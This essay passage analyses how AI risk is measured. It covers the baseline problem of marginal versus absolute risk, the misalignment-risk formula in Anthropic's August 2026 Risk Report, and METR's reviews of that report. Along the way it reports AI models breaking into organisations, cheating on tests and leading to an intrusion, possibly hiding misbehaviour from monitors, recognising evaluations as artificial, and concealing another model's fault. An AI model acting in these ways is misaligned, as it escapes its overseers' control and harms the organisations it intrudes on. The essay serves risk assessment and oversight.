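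Using competitors' models as the baseline can produce the same drift with nobody responsible for it. Suppose two companies alternate over ten releases, and each finds that its new model carries 10% more risk than the rival's latest. After the tenth release, the risk is 2.6 times its starting level, yet each company can say that it never went far beyond what was already on the market.

The drift is also hard to detect. A trial with 150 people can easily miss a 10% rise, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that even much larger effects can be missed. A developer that tests each model against its predecessor could therefore find "no significant difference" ten times in a row. Even if each result were reported honestly, together they would be badly misleading about the total rise. Comparing the tenth model with the original baseline would be a much more sensitive test, because the cumulative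 rise would be 159%.

The pre-AI baseline gets harder to observe every year. Researchers who want a control group without AI already have to block it on people's devices, and soon there may be few volunteers who are used to working that way. Anthropic has this problem with automated research, because its policy refers to a doubling over "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". No leading laboratory still works without AI, so the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would now progress without it. The background risk may also have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Better vaccines would lower it, and cheaper laboratory equipment might raise it. A fixed baseline should therefore mean today's world without AI models, rather than the world of 2020.

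### The case for marginal risk, and the objections

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for measuring marginal risk in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that researchers should measure how much risk openly released models add beyond existing technology such as web search, and found that most studies of misuse had not adequately shown this added risk.

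One advantage of this approach is that researchers can measure a difference with an uplift trial. Nobody can run a trial to find the total probability of a biological attack, which depends on how many people want to carry one out, what materials they can get and how effective the police are. Most of those unknowns affect the groups with and without the AI equally.

Marginal risk also shows how much a safeguard helps, which an absolute risk figure alone does not. Suppose a filter stops a model from explaining a dangerous technique, but anyone can download a free model that explains it just as well. If 30 in 10,000 attackers would succeed without the filter and 29 with it, the filter prevents very little, and it also hinders doctors and biologists who have good reasons to ask. The developer would probably do more good by spending the money on something else.

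The objections are mostly about how companies use the measure. In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen object that saying a model adds little risk means almost nothing until the developer names the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that developers choose very different baselines, and their warning about a "boiling frog" describes the ten releases above.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, have examined the practice of companies judging their risk relative to competitors. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This could lead to a spiral in which companies keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The framework sets conditions that would slow such a spiral. OpenAI would first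 confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The condition about overall risk matters most, and it raises the problem of overdetermination again. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add almost nothing to the overall risk, so the condition is easy to meet. But the second release also makes the danger much harder to undo, which a marginal estimate made on the day of release leaves out. A government that could have persuaded one company to withdraw its model now has to persuade two.

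Competitors' safeguards are also partly secret. A developer can test a rival's public model, but it cannot see how the rival monitors use or how often it bans users. If the developer underestimates those protections, it will overestimate the background risk and so understate its own contribution.

Similar reasoning affects whether a company will ever stop development, since one company's pause appears to change little if others will build the same systems anyway. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The argument that others will build the systems anyway is reasonable for any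 single company, but if every company accepts it, each will have a marginal risk near zero and none will stop.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth having. Deciding how much danger is acceptable instead requires a limit on total risk, set in advance and measured from a baseline that does not change when someone releases a new model.

### The August 2026 formula

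Anthropic's second report, the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, takes a more formal approach to one threat, with eight numbered claims leading to an overall rating. Anthropic now calls this threat misalignment in high-stakes settings. The report mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

The starting definition treats misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs. A computation is misaligned if it influences or could plausibly influence the output, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution (the document that sets out Claude's intended character). The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations that safeguards don't prevent.

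Anthropic divides this total into three parts. One is harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data. Another is harm that arises naturally but falls outside the eight pathways on Anthropic's list, such as hiding weaknesses in code or escaping onto outside computers. The rest is "covered" risk, which comes from naturally arising misalignment through one of the eight pathways. It has three sources: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive (it shows up across many situations), and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each source:

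Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Source | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Examples exist, but expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate it |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to mitigate it |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate it |

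Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition, and doubts it is useful, because nobody can measure the terms. But laying out the terms lets readers see which claim a critic is rejecting, which they can't tell from an overall verdict of "very low".

Even when the formula is used only for accounting, its last term has to be an average weighted by harm. Suppose half of all failures would do 1 unit of harm, and safeguards would prevent all of it. The other half would do 100 units, and safeguards would prevent 80%. The average harm is 50.5 and the average share that gets through is 10%, which multiply to about 5. The real figure is 10, because safeguards prevent a smaller share of the harm from the worse failures. That seems likely to be true of AI systems too.

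A catastrophe might also need two kinds of misalignment at once. For example, a model known to cheat on tests might hide evidence that another model has a rarer and more dangerous fault. Each kind of misalignment would be a full cause of the harm. Adding the harm to both rows would count it twice, and splitting it would require a convention like the Shapley value.

The formula also has no term for background risk. If managers would have released a dangerous system whatever the safety test showed, the formula does not determine whether the falsified test caused the harm that followed. That depends on what it means for harm to come "from" a computation, and the but-for and NESS tests differ on this.

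The eight claims are also far from independent. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without Anthropic's monitoring detecting it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims fail if this one is wrong. If a model could hide its misbehavior, it would be harder both to know whether severe misalignment exists and to limit the damage. Two of the terms would then both be too low, and the error in the product would be much larger than the error in either.

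Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain the effects of an unknown, pervasive fault. If such a fault exists, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, so there is less reason to expect its monitoring to catch it. The objection is right, because the estimate should use a safeguard's success rate when the other safeguards have failed, not its usual success rate. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic noticed Claude's break-ins at three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

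Anthropic argues that each of the eight pathways is either unlikely or would be caught, and that the list is good enough to support a conclusion about the overall risk. Mowshowitz replies that if you designed your defences with those eight dangers in mind, dealing with them is little evidence that you could deal with a ninth. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this objection, because it grew out of cheating on a test, while most of the pathways describe deliberate sabotage.

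### Ratings that are hard to compare

In February, Anthropic rated sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company rated misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The models may have become more dangerous, but at least three other things also changed.

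First, the range of harms that count has widened. The February report was about "catastrophic" outcomes. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview referred to actions that contribute to "later significantly harmful outcomes", and the August report keeps that broader phrase in its description of the threat. The same model could therefore get a higher rating.

The February threat model also included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to Mowshowitz, the August one excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, which he thinks leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI. On the grid, an agent that trips the wrong line by accident causes the blackout just as much as one that does it deliberately, so a report that counts only the deliberate act measures something closer to culpability than to harm.

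Third, Anthropic changed how it treats doubt. Its eight claims would support a rating of "very low" for covered risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was sensible, but it means the rating combines an estimate of risk with the company's confidence in that estimate, and readers can't separate the two.

The other ratings changed as well. The risk from automated research rose from "very low" in February to low, although ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says that it "stays" at low. The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons got worse retroactively, because of what Anthropic had learned about the past and not because its models had changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company discovered that those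 filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

None of these labels comes with a number, so they can hide the gradual increase in risk that an absolute measure is supposed to reveal. In the example of the ten releases, the yearly risk grew from 1% to 2.6%, and it could have been labelled "low" throughout.

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and it tends to accept the rating but criticise the evidence for it. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. It also objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

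METR adds that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is better evidence about the model's abilities than about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Millions of users would probably have come across any dramatic new ability, but a few weeks can't rule out a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, because it would almost certainly not happen in that time.

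METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

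Reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but neither used it nor redacted anything. For a second review, of the section on automated research, METR saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

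That second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, though it is useful only if the company acts on it. Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between its two reports, and Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold that a model crosses without apparent harm. If a developer moves a threshold whenever a model reaches it, risk could rise gradually, as it could under a rule that compares each model only with the one before.
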